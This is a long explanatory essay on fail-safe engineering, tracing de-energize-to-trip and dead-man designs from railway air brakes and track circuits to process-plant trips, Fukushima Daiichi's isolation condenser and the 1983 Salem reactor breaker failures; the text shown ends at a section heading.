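# De-Energize-to-Trip and Dead-Man Designs as Fail-Safe Defaults

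## How a machine can be made to stop by default

A machine stops by default if it can run only while it receives something from outside, such as electric current, air pressure, a message or the grip of a hand. When that input is lost, the machine shuts down without anybody having to notice the trouble or give an order. Engineers call this design fail-safe and use it in train brakes, railway signals, chemical plants, lawn mowers and software. The same design choice now arises for AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that take actions through tools over many steps. An agent can be designed to run until somebody stops it or only while somebody keeps authorising it.

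A factory conveyor with a red stop button keeps running until someone presses the button, even if its attendant collapses. An electric lawn mower with a sprung lever on its handle, by contrast, runs only while the user squeezes the lever, so the blades stop if the user collapses and lets go. US law requires the blades of a walk-behind mower to stop within three seconds of the lever's release.

The effect of a cut wire depends on the circuit behind the control. Suppose pressing the conveyor's stop button completes a circuit, and the current disconnects the motor. If the wire is cut, the button does nothing, and probably nobody will find out until they press it. Emergency stops on industrial machines normally work the other way round. Current flows through the button all the time and pressing it breaks the circuit, so a cut wire has the same effect as a press. The belt stops, perhaps at a bad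 moment, but the fault is obvious. A held lever can use either kind of circuit.

| Control | Circuit | Operator collapses | Wire is cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button | Pressing completes it | Machine runs on | Machine runs on; button is useless |
| Stop button | Pressing breaks it | Machine runs on | Machine stops |
| Held lever | Letting go completes it | Machine stops | Machine runs on; letting go does nothing |
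| Held lever | Letting go breaks it | Machine stops | Machine stops |

A trip is the action that takes a machine or process to its safe state. In a de-energize-to-trip design, power keeps the machine in operation, so losing power causes the trip. An energize-to-trip design needs power to cause the trip, so a power failure disables the trip. Some equipment fits neither description. A motor-driven valve, for instance, may stay where it was when the power failed, which engineers call failing as is.

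The conveyor's button is a kill switch, a means of stopping a system on command, however well it is wired. If nobody gives the command, the system keeps running, so somebody has to be present, see the danger and reach the control in time. A default stop requires none of this, but it doesn't protect against every danger. The mower's lever does nothing for a bystander whose foot is under the deck while the user looks the other way and keeps squeezing. Many machines have both kinds of control for this reason, and machine-safety standards treat the emergency stop as a supplement to guards and interlocks.

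### Energy, a signal, or a person

Energy, a signal or an operator's confirmation can keep a machine running that otherwise stops by default. Losing the energy releases a spring, a weight or stored pressure, which stops the machine. A signal arrives only while conditions are good. An operator confirms by keeping up or repeating some action. American railways had put all three into service by 1904.

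The air brake shows how a loss of energy can stop a machine, although George Westinghouse's first version worked the opposite way. In 1869 he fitted a locomotive on the Pennsylvania Railroad with a steam-driven pump that compressed air into a reservoir. A pipe ran from the reservoir back under the cars, and when the driver let air into the pipe, it pushed the brakes on. Westinghouse wrote in *Improvement in steam-power air-brakes and signals* (Google Patents), one of two patents he obtained on March 5, 1872, that a break anywhere in the pipe made it useless for braking from that point to the rear of the train.

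To remedy this, he gave each car its own air supply. The other patent of that day, *Improvement in steam air-brakes* (Google Patents), puts an auxiliary reservoir under each car and fills it from the locomotive. If the main reservoir or a brake pipe ruptures, air from the auxiliary reservoir applies the brakes. The companion patent covers cars that separate or leave the rails. A stem hangs beneath the car, clear of the ground in normal running. In a derailment, it strikes the ground or the ties and releases a catch, and a spring then turns a valve that lets the stored air into the brakes. A cord tied to the hose coupling turns the same valve when a coupling breaks.

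Railways went on to use a brake that applies when air pressure falls. *Electrical and Automatic Air Brake Equipment Instructions (Interborough)*, a June 1904 manual for New York subway staff, describes how it works. To apply the brake, the motorman lowers the pressure in the train pipe. A device on each car called the triple valve responds by letting air from that car's reservoir into its brake cylinder. Air from the main reservoirs releases the brakes and recharges the cars. A burst hose also lowers the pressure in the train pipe, so it applies the brakes too. The fail-safe brake dates from 1872, as a brochure by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) makes clear, though popular accounts sometimes date it to 1869. ASME's shorter landmark page, *Westinghouse Automatic Air Brake*, gives both years.

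Loss of pressure in the pipe triggers the air brake, but stored air applies it, so a car whose reservoir has leaked empty has no working air brake. Many similar designs also stop on loss of energy only if the energy needed to stop them was stored beforehand and is still available.

### The track circuit

William Robinson, an American inventor, made a similar reversal with railway signals in the same years and left a fuller record of his reasoning. *The Invention of the Track Circuit* (American Railway Association, 1922) reprints much of it. In 1870 he installed an automatic signal at Kinzua, Pennsylvania. When a train entered a section of track, its wheels pressed a lever that closed a circuit through a relay, an electrically operated switch. The relay then held its own circuit closed and kept the signal at danger until the train reached a reset lever further on. The installation worked,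 and the railway was satisfied.

Robinson looked for weaknesses anyway and found several. If a train broke in two, the front half would reach the second lever and clear the signal while the rear half was still on the section. A train that entered from a siding or from the far end would never touch the first lever. And if a wire broke or the battery failed, the signal would show all clear even when a train was on the section. This third fault arose because only a current indicated that a train was on the line, so the system lost that indication when the current failed.

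His closed circuit reversed this. He insulated a section of track, about a mile long, from its neighbours and connected a weak battery across the two rails at one end and a relay across them at the other. When the section is empty, current runs down one rail, through the relay and back along the other. This keeps the relay energized, and the relay keeps a second circuit closed, which holds the signal at safe. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the rails, and the current returns to the battery through them instead of through the relay. The relay releases, the signal circuit opens, and a counterweight moves the signal to danger. Any pair of wheels does this anywhere in the section, so even part of a train is enough to set the signal to danger.

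The rail current is too weak to move a signal, but it arrives only if the battery has charge, the rails are unbroken, and no train is on them. Robinson patented this closed circuit in France in February 1872 and in the United States on August 20 of that year, and by 1873 he was advertising his signals as detectors of broken rails. William Sykes, a London signalling engineer, had tried a short length of track circuit at Brixton in the 1860s, so Robinson was probably not the first to detect a train through the rails. The closed-circuit system is his, however, and *Dr William Robinson’s Enduring Contribution to Railway Safety and Productivity* (Szacsvay, 2023) says it is still the basis of most signalling systems.

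Robinson overstated the safety of his circuit in a circular of September 1872, which claimed that failure of the battery "cannot possibly be productive of disastrous results". This was true of the battery feeding the rails, but not of the one powering the warning gong when he demonstrated the system at the State Fair in Erie that year. The gong rang when the relay released and closed the gong's circuit, so a dead battery in that circuit would have left it silent with a car on the track. The American Railway Association account treats the choice between an open and a closed local circuit as a minor detail. It may be minor in patent law, but it matters a good deal for safety, because one component that needs power to give its warning can defeat the fail-safe design of all the others.

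### The dead-man's handle

The third kind came with electric trains. A steam locomotive had a fireman as well as a driver, and the fireman could usually stop the train if the driver fell ill. How It Works' *What is the dead man's handle?* explains that electric trains didn't need a fireman, so the driver was alone in the cab. The usual device was a flat knob on top of the controller handle, with a spring under it weak enough that the driver could hold the knob down without effort.

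The Interborough company, which opened the New York subway in 1904, described its dead-man device in *The New York Subway*. If the motorman takes his hand off the controller while the train is moving, the device cuts the power and applies the brakes. The company called the device a recent invention and claimed to be the first to put it to practical use, but did not name the inventor.

The subway's trains also show how the three kinds combine. According to *The New York Subway Instruction Car* (1904), releasing the handle in a running position shut off the current at once and set the emergency brakes. Running past a stop signal also set the brakes, whether the motorman had missed the signal or ignored it. Robinson's signals had relied on the driver to see a signal at danger and stop the train. In New York, the motorman's confirmation (holding the handle) and the signal both acted through the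 air brake, so both depended on the reservoirs under the cars.

The handle detects pressure on a knob. A slumped body can supply that pressure, so later vigilance devices require the driver to respond at intervals.

### Missed trips, false trips and resets

The safe state is the condition that a protection system is meant to reach. For a train, this is usually standing still with the brakes on, but in some processes the safe state is not a stopped one.

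A protection system can fail in two ways. It can miss a trip that is needed, and engineers call the cause of a missed trip a dangerous failure. For example, Robinson's first signal showed all clear over an occupied track because a wire had broken. It can also trip when no trip is needed, which engineers call a spurious trip, as when a leaking hose stops a train between stations though nothing else is wrong. Designing a machine to stop by default mostly means turning missed trips into spurious ones. Before 1872, a flat battery in Robinson's system left a train undetected, but afterwards it held trains unnecessarily at a red signal. The conversion is never complete. Rust on the rails can keep the wheels from making good contact, so that current still reaches the relay when a vehicle is on the section. A relay whose contacts have stuck together stays closed even when the current stops.

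Adding a second device helps only if the same event does not disable both. Westinghouse's 1872 design had two brake pipes, so that either could operate the brakes if the other broke. But both ran under the same cars, so a train that parted in the middle would sever both. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent parts. The reservoirs gave better protection because each car carried its own, so nothing had to reach it from the locomotive when the brakes were needed.

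After a trip, most protective systems latch, meaning they stay tripped until a person resets them, even if the original cause has gone away. Without a latch, a machine that stopped because of a loose wire would start again when the wire made contact, possibly while someone was reaching into it. A latch also means someone has to come and find out what happened. On industrial machines, the reset only permits a restart, and starting the machine takes a separate, deliberate action. The track circuit is a reasonable exception. Its signal clears automatically when the train leaves, because the returning current is evidence that the section is empty.

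### Silence as a trigger

"Dead man's switch" can also mean the opposite, a device that *starts* something when a person stops responding. The best-known is the Soviet Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, which was meant to make a nuclear launch possible even if an attack had killed the whole leadership. Accounts differ over how much of the process was automatic. The US Strategic Air Command had a smaller system that, once armed, would detonate a bomber's weapons if the aircraft dropped below a set height. Some computer programs publish a file or send a letter when their owner has not logged in for a week.

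Both meanings of "dead-man device" involve the same trigger, the loss of a signal from a person, and in both the cause of that loss is ambiguous, since a broken radio and a dead commander produce the same silence. A train that stops because its driver briefly lifted a hand loses only a few minutes, but a missile force that launches because a line went down cannot take it back. From here on, "dead-man device" means a control that stops the machine when the operator lets go of it or leaves.

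Computer security developed a similar rule separately. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, lists "fail-safe defaults" among its design principles. A system should refuse access unless it finds a reason to permit it, rather than permit access unless it finds a reason to refuse. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. They argued that a programmer's mistake under the first rule tends to lock out someone entitled to enter, who will soon complain, much as operators notice a false trip. Under the second rule, a mistake tends to let in someone who should have been kept out, which is like a missed trip, and in ordinary use nobody may ever notice it.

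The likeness is limited because Saltzer and Schroeder's default applies only when nobody has granted permission. It does not by itself end a permission that someone granted last month and forgot. Revoking that permission requires a person to remember it and issue a command, which is also the weakness of the kill switch. Closing this gap requires a lease, a permission that expires at a fixed time unless someone renews it.

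## Deciding whether stopping is the safe state

An expired lease or a released handle helps only if the trip leaves the machine less dangerous than before. A mower is less dangerous once it stops, but a scrapyard crane that holds its load with an electromagnet drops the load when the current stops. The designer therefore has to decide what the safe state is before choosing a circuit, and two parts of the same machine may need different safe states.

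The designer first lists the hazards and writes beside each one the action that removes it, such as stopping a flow, draining a vessel or opening a vent. Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety* explains that the hazard analysis determines the action before engineers decide how to carry it out. The designer then works out what each part would do if it lost power. Mains electricity, batteries, compressed air and the control signal can fail one at a time, so each is worth checking separately.

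| On loss of power, the part should | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Close | Fuel valve on a furnace, shut by a spring | The fire goes out without fuel |
| Open | Cooling-water valve on a reactor that makes its own heat | The reaction goes on heating after the power fails |
| Stay as is | Valves of the cooling system at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 2 | The reactor may still need the cooling it is getting |
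| Stop in a controlled way | Large spinning drum | It would coast for minutes if the motor simply lost power, so the drive brakes it first |
| Hand over to a backup | Pumps that cool a nuclear reactor | The fuel gives off heat long after shutdown |

A stop can also be limited to part of a machine. The safety consultancy Kenexis describes a Claus reactor, which recovers sulfur from waste gas, where shutting off the oxygen is better than tripping the entire unit. It also warns that most hazard reviews fail to check for safety actions that are dangerous only in combination.

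### The isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi

Sometimes a valve must be open to prevent one hazard and closed to prevent another. Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had eight such valves in its isolation condenser, which cooled the reactor when the normal condenser was unavailable. The system had two identical cooling loops, or trains, with four of the valves in each. Steam from the reactor passed through tubes in a tank of water, condensed and flowed back. According to the Science Council of Japan's *Reflections and Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (Second Report)* (2017), the isolation condenser could run for about eight hours without AC power or an outside water supply.

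The same pipes carried reactor steam out of the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, so a broken pipe could have released radioactive material. A DC-powered circuit was designed to detect a break and signal all the valves to close. The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) explains that the circuit sent the same signal when it lost power. The report calls the loss of cooling an "unanticipated side effect" of that fail-safe logic.

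The earthquake struck at 14:46 on March 11, 2011. The reactor shut down, outside power failed, and the plant's diesel generators started within about a minute. At 14:52 both trains of the condenser came on automatically. They cooled the reactor faster than the 55°C an hour that the operating manual allowed, and at 15:03 the operators shut both off. The operators then controlled the pressure with train A alone, opening its valve 3A three times for about two minutes each. They closed it for the last time at 15:34. The tsunami reached Unit 1 less than three minutes later, and the unit lost all its AC and DC power.

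The valves' next movement depended on which power supply failed first. AC motors drove the two valves inside the containment, DC motors drove the two outside, and each valve needed 20 to 30 seconds of power to close. If DC failed first, the detection circuit triggered a closure, and the AC motors could still close the inner valves. If AC failed first, the inner valves stayed open and only the outer ones could close. The Science Council of Japan adopts an analysis by the Atomic Energy Society of Japan, in which the inner valves of train A had enough time to close almost completely.

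| Train A valve | Location | Motor supply | Just before the tsunami | After the power failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Inside containment | AC | Open | Probably almost closed |
| 2A | Outside | DC | Open | Closed |
| 3A | Outside | DC | Closed by the operator | Closed |
| 4A | Inside containment | AC | Open | Probably almost closed |

The two "probably" entries remain in dispute. A parliamentary commission said that there was no possible scenario in which AC power outlasted DC power. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, in its *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014), found that such a scenario exists and is consistent with the flooding of the equipment, but that it would be hard to confirm. The regulator called the position of valves 1A and 4A unclear and concluded that the inner valves in train B had stayed open.

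The control room's indicators had also lost power, and the operators at first assumed that the condenser was running. Some DC power came back around 18:00, and they found both outer valves of train A shut. At 18:18 they opened them, heard steam, saw a plume and told the site's emergency centre that the condenser was working. Seven minutes later they closed valve 3A again without telling the centre. By about 18:30, according to the National Research Council, they were convinced that the condenser was not cooling the reactor. The site director did not understand this until about 23:50, some eight hours after the tsunami. Meanwhile, the operators had asked the emergency centre for batteries to open the reactor's relief valves so that they could pump in water at low pressure. The centre did not act for several hours, possibly because staff there believed that the condenser was still running.

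The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), told the working group in July 2013 that it had never considered losing AC and DC power together and had neither manuals nor training for it. Its regular tests moved the valves one at a time so that no steam entered the condenser. The tests showed that the valves worked but gave operators no chance to learn what a running condenser looked or sounded like.

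The working group judged that fail-as-is valves would have kept the condenser running for about eight hours after the tsunami and delayed the meltdown, but it was not certain that the delay would have prevented one. But its own timeline weakens this argument. Valve 3A was already shut when the power failed, and a fail-as-is valve would have stayed shut. Train A had been open for only about six of the previous 34 minutes. Fail-as-is valves would therefore have provided the eight hours of cooling only if the wave had arrived while the train was open, or if somebody had reopened 3A soon afterwards. Reopening it would have been more useful with fail-as-is valves, because the two inner valves, which nobody could reach, would still have been open.

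TEPCO's account differs on how much the condenser could have done by the evening. In December 2011 a newspaper reported an official analysis finding that Unit 1 would not have melted down if the condenser had started within an hour of the tsunami. TEPCO's *Comments concerning the page 2 article in the December 9 morning edition* (2011) replied that, in its own simulation, the water had fallen to the top of the fuel by 17:46, so the core would have been damaged whether or not the condenser ran after 18:18. The two calculations are compatible, since 18:18 was more than two and a half hours after the wave. TEPCO added that its operators had followed the manual and made no oversights. That doesn't answer the working group's main criticism, that TEPCO had not prepared for a long loss of power.

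The accounts also conflict over why the operators shut off both trains at 15:03. TEPCO has always cited the limit on the cooling rate. Several operators told the parliamentary commission that the pressure was dropping quickly and they wanted to check for a leak. The Nuclear Regulation Authority could not settle the point because the parliamentary library refused to release the testimony.

Unit 2 had a different cooling system, driven by the reactor's own steam, and its valves did fail as is. The system had switched itself off at 15:28 because the water level was high. Operators restarted it at 15:39, and the unit lost power two minutes later. The valves stayed open and the system ran for about 70 hours, although nobody could control it. If the power had failed three minutes earlier, the valves would presumably have kept the system off. The emergency centre doubted that Unit 2's cooling was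 working and thought the unit was in more trouble than Unit 1. Unit 2 also melted down after the system stopped, because the staff had not managed to set up another source of water in time.

Fail as is leaves a machine in its current state, so it suits equipment that is nearly always in the right one. It did not suit Unit 1's condenser, because operators kept switching it on and off. The designers could instead have made loss of power to the detection circuit trigger an alarm rather than a pipe-break signal. They could also have made only the outer valves close on loss of power, since people had some chance of reopening those, but this would have meant relying on a single valve in each pipe to contain a leak. Either choice would have required them to consider how a power failure would affect both the risk from a broken pipe and the risk of the reactor overheating.

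### When engineers choose energize to trip

Some protective actions do harm when they aren't needed. Carbon dioxide puts out a fire by displacing oxygen, and it can kill anyone still in the room. A system that released the gas in every power cut would endanger people even when there was no fire, so designers normally make the release require power. Other protective actions, such as starting a large pump, are hard to perform without power.

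A system that injects an inhibitor, a chemical that stops a runaway reaction, can be designed either to energize or to de-energize to trip. Risknowlogy lists the injection among the actions that may need energy. But *Energise to trip?*, by the British consultants Foord and Howard, shows one reactor with two inhibitor systems, one labelled energize to trip and the other de-energize to trip. If a plant stores the inhibitor under pressure behind a valve that springs open, the injection needs no power at the critical moment. The designer then has to consider false trips, each of which may ruin a batch.

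The hydrocracker, a refinery reactor that breaks heavy oil into diesel and other fuels, shows how a costly false trip can decide whether stopping is the safe state. Kenexis president Ed Marszal explains the case in a podcast. The reaction gives off heat, which speeds it up, so it can run away until the outlet pipe melts and the contents escape as a huge jet of flame. Opening a valve to release the pressure removes hydrogen and slows the reaction. By the table above, that valve should open when it loses power.

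Opening the valve can damage the vessel, however. The vessel is carbon steel with a thin lining of expensive alloy, and at pressures of up to about 3,000 pounds per square inch, hydrogen seeps into the metal. If the pressure drops suddenly, the hydrogen rushes back out and can peel the lining off the steel. Repeated trips will eventually do this, though a single one probably won't. Engineers therefore choose a valve that needs air to open. If the air supply fails, the valve stays closed and an alarm alerts the operators, who can bring the unit down slowly.

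The usual design combines both principles. The electrical side is de-energize to trip, so the solenoid valve sends air to the main valve when the current stops. The pneumatic side is energize to trip, because only air pressure can open the main valve. Like Westinghouse's reservoirs, a bottle beside the main valve stores the energy for the trip. It holds enough compressed air to operate the valve three times, and check valves keep that air from leaking back into the supply line if it loses pressure.

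### What IEC 61511 requires

IEC 61511 is the process industry's standard for automatic safety systems. Its first part, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016, second edition), sets requirements for designing, installing, operating and maintaining these systems. It permits energize-to-trip designs, but Kenexis (2023) notes that it also requires designers to record the choice for every device.

Clause 11.2.11 applies to any device that does not go to its safe state when it loses its supply of electricity, air or hydraulic pressure. Marszal, who has worked on the American committee for the standard since 1994, reads the clause aloud in the Kenexis podcast. The plant must detect and raise an alarm for both loss of the supply and loss of the circuit's integrity, such as a broken wire. It must then act on the alarm under clause 11.3, which can mean shutting down if the plant still has the power to do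 so. Otherwise, people or other equipment must take over the protective function until the fault is repaired.

A voltmeter or pressure gauge is enough to detect a lost supply. A broken wire is harder to detect, because an energize-to-trip circuit normally carries no signal. The usual method is to send a current too weak to operate the device through the wire and measure the voltage across a resistor at the far end. Low pressure indicates a leak in an air line, but only in the part already under pressure. The tubing that fills only during a trip often goes unmonitored.

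The 2003 edition had a third requirement, a backup supply. The 2016 edition reduced this to a note that batteries, air reservoirs or a second gas supply can improve reliability. Marszal says the committee gave way to people who did not want the requirement, and that the result is arguably a little less safe. Kenexis still recommends a backup wherever possible, but Marszal accepts that running a second three-phase supply to the motor of a six-foot valve may be unreasonable if an alarm gives people time to make the plant safe by other means.

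That exception depends on the alarm. If the alarm shares a power supply with the trip, it loses power at the same time, as the indicators did at Unit 1. The people responding to it also need another way to reach the safe state, which the operators at Unit 1 did not have ready.

### How strong the case for de-energize to trip is

Foord and Howard found only a paragraph or two of published guidance on the choice, most of it about being "fail safe". They concluded that the decision is less clear-cut than it looks and that designers need to consider more than the trip circuit.

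*Energise or De-Energise to Trip?* (Foord and Howard, 2007) gives common-cause failure as the traditional argument for de-energize to trip. One power cut can disable every energize-to-trip function on the same supply, and it may also be what upset the process. Foord and Howard point out that backup supplies and automatic fault detection are now very different from those of the last century, which weakens this argument where a plant has invested in them.

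Foord and Howard's other argument holds up better today. They concluded that energize to trip can be made to work but is inherently more complex and offers more ways to get it wrong, and they asked whether everyone involved understands the complexity. A de-energize-to-trip valve mainly needs its spring to work and its exhaust to be clear. An energize-to-trip valve also needs a healthy supply, an unbroken circuit, working monitors on both, and a maintenance crew that responds to them over the life of the plant. For most functions, that is a good reason to choose de-energize to trip and accept some false trips.

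De-energize-to-trip systems often still contain parts that, like Robinson's gong, need energy to report danger. If a trip acts on a high temperature reading and the transmitter fails, its signal usually drops, which looks the same as a cool reactor. Foord and Howard mention a transmitter that works in reverse, so that a failed one reads as dangerously hot, but they warn that it creates other problems for the people who use and manage it.

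### A procedure, applied to a scrapyard crane

1. List the hazards and write down the action that removes each one.
2. For each part, ask what losing each supply would do at the worst moment in the machine's work.
3. If a spring, a weight or stored pressure can perform the action, and a false trip is tolerable, use de-energize to trip.
4. If losing power would itself cause harm, look for a part that holds its position without power. Failing that, provide a backup supply and an alarm that doesn't depend on the main one.
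5. Check the responses together, and make sure that somebody can find out what state the machine is in and change it.

The crane's two main hazards here are that the hoist can let the load run down and that the magnet can drop it. Holding the hoist drum still removes the first. The second lasts until the load is on the ground, so the magnet has to keep holding the load until then, and a power cut is most dangerous while the load is in the air.

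The hoist is a straightforward case for step 3. A spring presses the brake on and current holds it off, so a power cut stops the drum. A false trip leaves the load hanging, which is usually only a nuisance. The same approach would be dangerous for an ordinary electromagnet, because cutting the current would drop the load. An electropermanent magnet avoids this problem because it needs a pulse of current to grip or release but none to hold. If the crane keeps its ordinary electromagnet, it needs a backup battery that takes over without interruption and an alarm to warn the operator and anyone below.

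Step 5 then reveals a problem that arises only when the brake and magnet are combined. After a power cut, the brake holds the load in the air until the magnet's battery runs out and the load falls. The crane therefore needs a way to ease the brake off by hand to lower the load, and a battery that lasts longer than the lowering takes. The emergency stop should cut power to the motors but leave the magnet on.

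## Building a circuit that trips when power is lost

The crane's brake needs only a coil and a spring. Most protective trips pass through half a dozen parts or more, and a designer who has chosen de-energize to trip still has to check what happens when each part fails. Take a trip that shuts off the gas feed to a vessel when the pressure inside gets too high. While the plant runs normally, the loop works like this:

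1. A pressure switch on the vessel keeps its contact closed as long as the pressure is below the limit.
2. Current flows from the supply through a fuse, the closed contact and the coil of a relay.
3. The energized relay holds a second contact closed, which passes current to a solenoid valve, a small air valve worked by an electromagnet.
4. The energized solenoid valve feeds compressed air to the actuator on the main gas valve.
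5. The air compresses a strong spring and holds the main valve open.

If the pressure passes the limit, the switch opens and the relay loses its current. The relay's contact springs open and cuts the current to the solenoid valve. A small spring then moves the solenoid valve to a position where it blocks the air supply and vents the actuator. With no air holding it back, the large spring closes the main valve. None of these movements needs outside power.

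Plants now often use a pressure transmitter and a computer in place of the switch and relay. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes such a loop from the Norwegian offshore industry, in which the computer compares the reading with a limit and trips the valve by switching off the solenoid's current. The terminology can mislead newcomers because engineers name a relay contact after its position when the relay has no power. The contact that stays closed for years in this loop is therefore called "normally open".

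### What each fault does

| Fault | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wire to the pressure switch breaks | Relay loses current | False trip |
| Fuse blows | Relay and solenoid lose current | False trip |
| Relay coil burns out | Relay contact opens | False trip |
| Solenoid coil burns out | Solenoid valve vents the actuator | False trip |
| Air supply fails | Spring closes the main valve as the air pressure drops | False trip |
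| Pressure switch sticks closed | Relay stays energized at any pressure | Missed trip |
| Relay contact welds shut | Solenoid keeps its current after the relay releases | Missed trip |
| Solenoid's wire touches a live one | Solenoid gets current by another route | Missed trip |
| Solenoid valve's vent clogs | Air stays in the actuator | Missed trip |
| Main valve sticks open | Spring cannot move it | Missed trip |
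| Main valve's seat wears | Valve closes but gas leaks past | Partly missed trip |

The false trips in the table all come from losing current or air. The missed trips come from current or air that remains when it should be cut off, or from a part that can't move or seal. People notice a blown fuse at once because it shuts the valve. A welded contact changes nothing while the pressure is normal, so the plant can run for years without protection until a test or a real emergency exposes the fault.

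Designers therefore spend most of their effort on the lower half of the table. A contact welds when too much current melts its surfaces, so the fuse should blow well before that point. Two relays with their contacts in series still break the circuit if one contact welds. Some safety relays also link their contacts mechanically, so a welded contact prevents a separate monitoring contact from closing. If the restart circuit runs through the monitoring contact, the plant can't start again until someone replaces the relay.

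Stray current needs different precautions. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises against sharing a multicore cable between independent safety systems, or between a safety system and power circuits. While the plant is running, a computer can also check for stray current by switching its output off for a few milliseconds, too briefly to move the valve, and reading the voltage back. If the voltage hasn't dropped, another source is feeding the wire or the output is stuck on.

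A stuck pressure switch is harder to detect because its closed contact looks the same as that of a working switch. This is one reason HSE prefers transmitters, which give a continuous reading that operators or the control system can compare with a second instrument. A transmitter's signal usually runs from 4 to 20 milliamperes, so a broken wire gives zero, which no real pressure could produce. The designer still has to decide whether a reading outside the range should trip the plant or only raise an alarm.

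### Which failures are most common

The results in the last two columns of the table below follow from how each circuit works. The table doesn't show how often each fault occurs, but the slides by Foord and Howard give the share of relay and valve failures of each type, taken from David Smith's textbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk* (2001).

| Failure | Share | De-energize to trip | Energize to trip |
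|---|---|---|---|
| Relay contacts stay open | 80% of relay failures | False trip | Missed trip |
| Relay coil fails | 10% | False trip | Missed trip |
| Relay contacts short together | 10% | Missed trip | False trip |
| Valve passes fluid when shut | 60% of valve failures | Partly missed trip | Partly missed trip |
| Valve sticks | 20% | Missed trip, if it sticks open | Missed trip, if it sticks open |
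| Valve leaks to the outside | 15% | Separate hazard | Separate hazard |
| Valve blocks | 5% | Flow stops, like a false trip | Flow stops, like a false trip |

On these figures, 90 of every 100 relay failures in a de-energize-to-trip circuit cause a false trip and 10 cause a missed trip. With the same relay in an energize-to-trip circuit, 10 cause a false trip and 90 cause a missed trip. This difference is the strongest numerical argument for removing power to trip, and achieving it requires only choosing the right contact.

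A shutoff valve gains much less from a de-energize-to-trip circuit. Passing (leaking when closed) and sticking make up 80% of its failures, and both leave it unable to stop the flow completely, whether the circuit trips when power is lost or when it is applied. A spring still applies force to the valve after the power fails, but the valve may not move, or a worn seat may not seal.

These are shares of failures, so they don't show whether relays or valves fail more often. They also cover relays and valves in general, and the shares may differ with the type of circuit. A relay coil kept warm by current for ten years is probably more likely to burn out than one that carries current only during tests. "Passing" covers anything from a trickle to a serious leak, and a trickle may be harmless in a cooling-water line but dangerous in the gas supply to a furnace that has gone out.

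Other evidence still points to the valve as the weak part of the loop. HSE says actuators, a term it uses for both the valves and the equipment that moves them, are frequently the most unreliable part of a trip. According to Lundteigen, automatic checks typically find 80–99% of the dangerous failures in a safety system's computer and 70–90% in its sensors, but often none in its shutdown valves.

One remedy is to put two valves in series, so that the flow stops if either closes. Another is to move the valve partway while the plant is running, to show that it hasn't stuck. This doesn't test the seat, and HSE warns that it doesn't replace a full test. A limit switch can confirm that the valve has closed, but it shows only the valve's position. To find out whether the valve seals, somebody has to close it and measure the flow or pressure downstream.

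### What US reactor rules require

US law applies the same principle to nuclear reactors. Criterion 23 of the Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, adopted in 1971, covers the protection system, which detects dangerous conditions and shuts the reactor down. The system must fail into a safe state if it is disconnected, loses energy such as electricity or compressed air, or is exposed to harsh conditions such as fire, steam, flooding or radiation. The designer may choose another state only after showing that it is acceptable on some other defined basis. This allows for equipment such as an isolation condenser, where closing every valve on loss of power can do harm.

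The criterion covers lost connections, lost energy and a hostile environment. A trip mechanism that jams after losing power as intended is a different problem, which occurred twice in four days at a plant in New Jersey.

### Salem Unit 1, February 1983

Electromagnetic drives hold the control rods of a pressurized-water reactor such as Salem Unit 1 above the core. If the drives lose power, the rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction. At Salem, power reached the drives through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one would shut the reactor down.

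A breaker of this type stays closed until something releases it, and each one at Salem had two attachments that could release it. The undervoltage attachment had a coil that the protection system kept energized. When the coil lost voltage, a latch was supposed to release a lever, which would lift the trip bar and open the breaker. The shunt attachment opened the breaker when its coil received current. *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that in designs like this one the automatic signals went only to the undervoltage attachment, while the manual switch operated both.

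The breakers had given trouble before, as Dircks (1983), in *Salem Restart Evaluation*, records.

| Date | Unit | Occasion | Breakers that failed to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 20, 1982 | 2 | Routine test | One |
| January 6, 1983 | 2 | Low water in a steam generator | One |
| February 20, 1983 | 1 | Reactor trips | None |
| February 22, 1983 | 1 | Low water, at 20% power | Both |
| February 25, 1983 | 1 | Low water, at 12% power | Both |

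Plant staff blamed the January failure on dirt and corrosion in the undervoltage attachment. They cleaned, lubricated and readjusted that attachment and all those on Unit 1 while a representative of Westinghouse, the manufacturer, supervised. Both Unit 1 breakers worked on February 20.

Two days later, Unit 1 lost part of its electrical supply during startup, and with it feedwater control. The water level in the steam generators fell until the protection system signaled a trip, but neither breaker opened. The operators had already spent about 20 seconds assessing the upset and had decided to trip the reactor by hand. NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a later analysis of the events, places their action about three seconds after the automatic signal. Because the manual trip followed so closely, nobody noticed that the automatic trip had failed, and the plant restarted.

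On February 25 the water fell too low again, and both breakers stayed closed. This time the operators took 25 seconds to trip the reactor by hand, according to the later analysis, or about 30 according to the regulator's same-day bulletin. The manual switch opened the breakers by sending current to the shunt coils, so the shutdown depended on the part of the design that needed power.

The operators acted on what they saw happening to the plant, and did not realise until about half an hour later that the protection system had failed. Some of them didn't trust the alarm panel, and those interviewed could not say whether a red light on the status panel meant that the system had demanded a trip or that a breaker had opened. NRC inspectors arrived the next day. Their questions led the company to re-examine its computer printout, which showed that both breakers had also failed on February 22.

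The reactor was not damaged, partly because it was running at low power. In the worst case that Dircks considers, the pressure stays within design limits if operators trip the turbine within about 90 seconds of losing feedwater, even if the reactor is still running. The later NRC analysis estimated about a 1 in 400 chance of core damage for each event, assuming that operators would fail to trip the reactor by hand one time in ten. The 1 in 400 estimate is probably too high for these events because the model did not account for the low power.

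### Why both latches stuck

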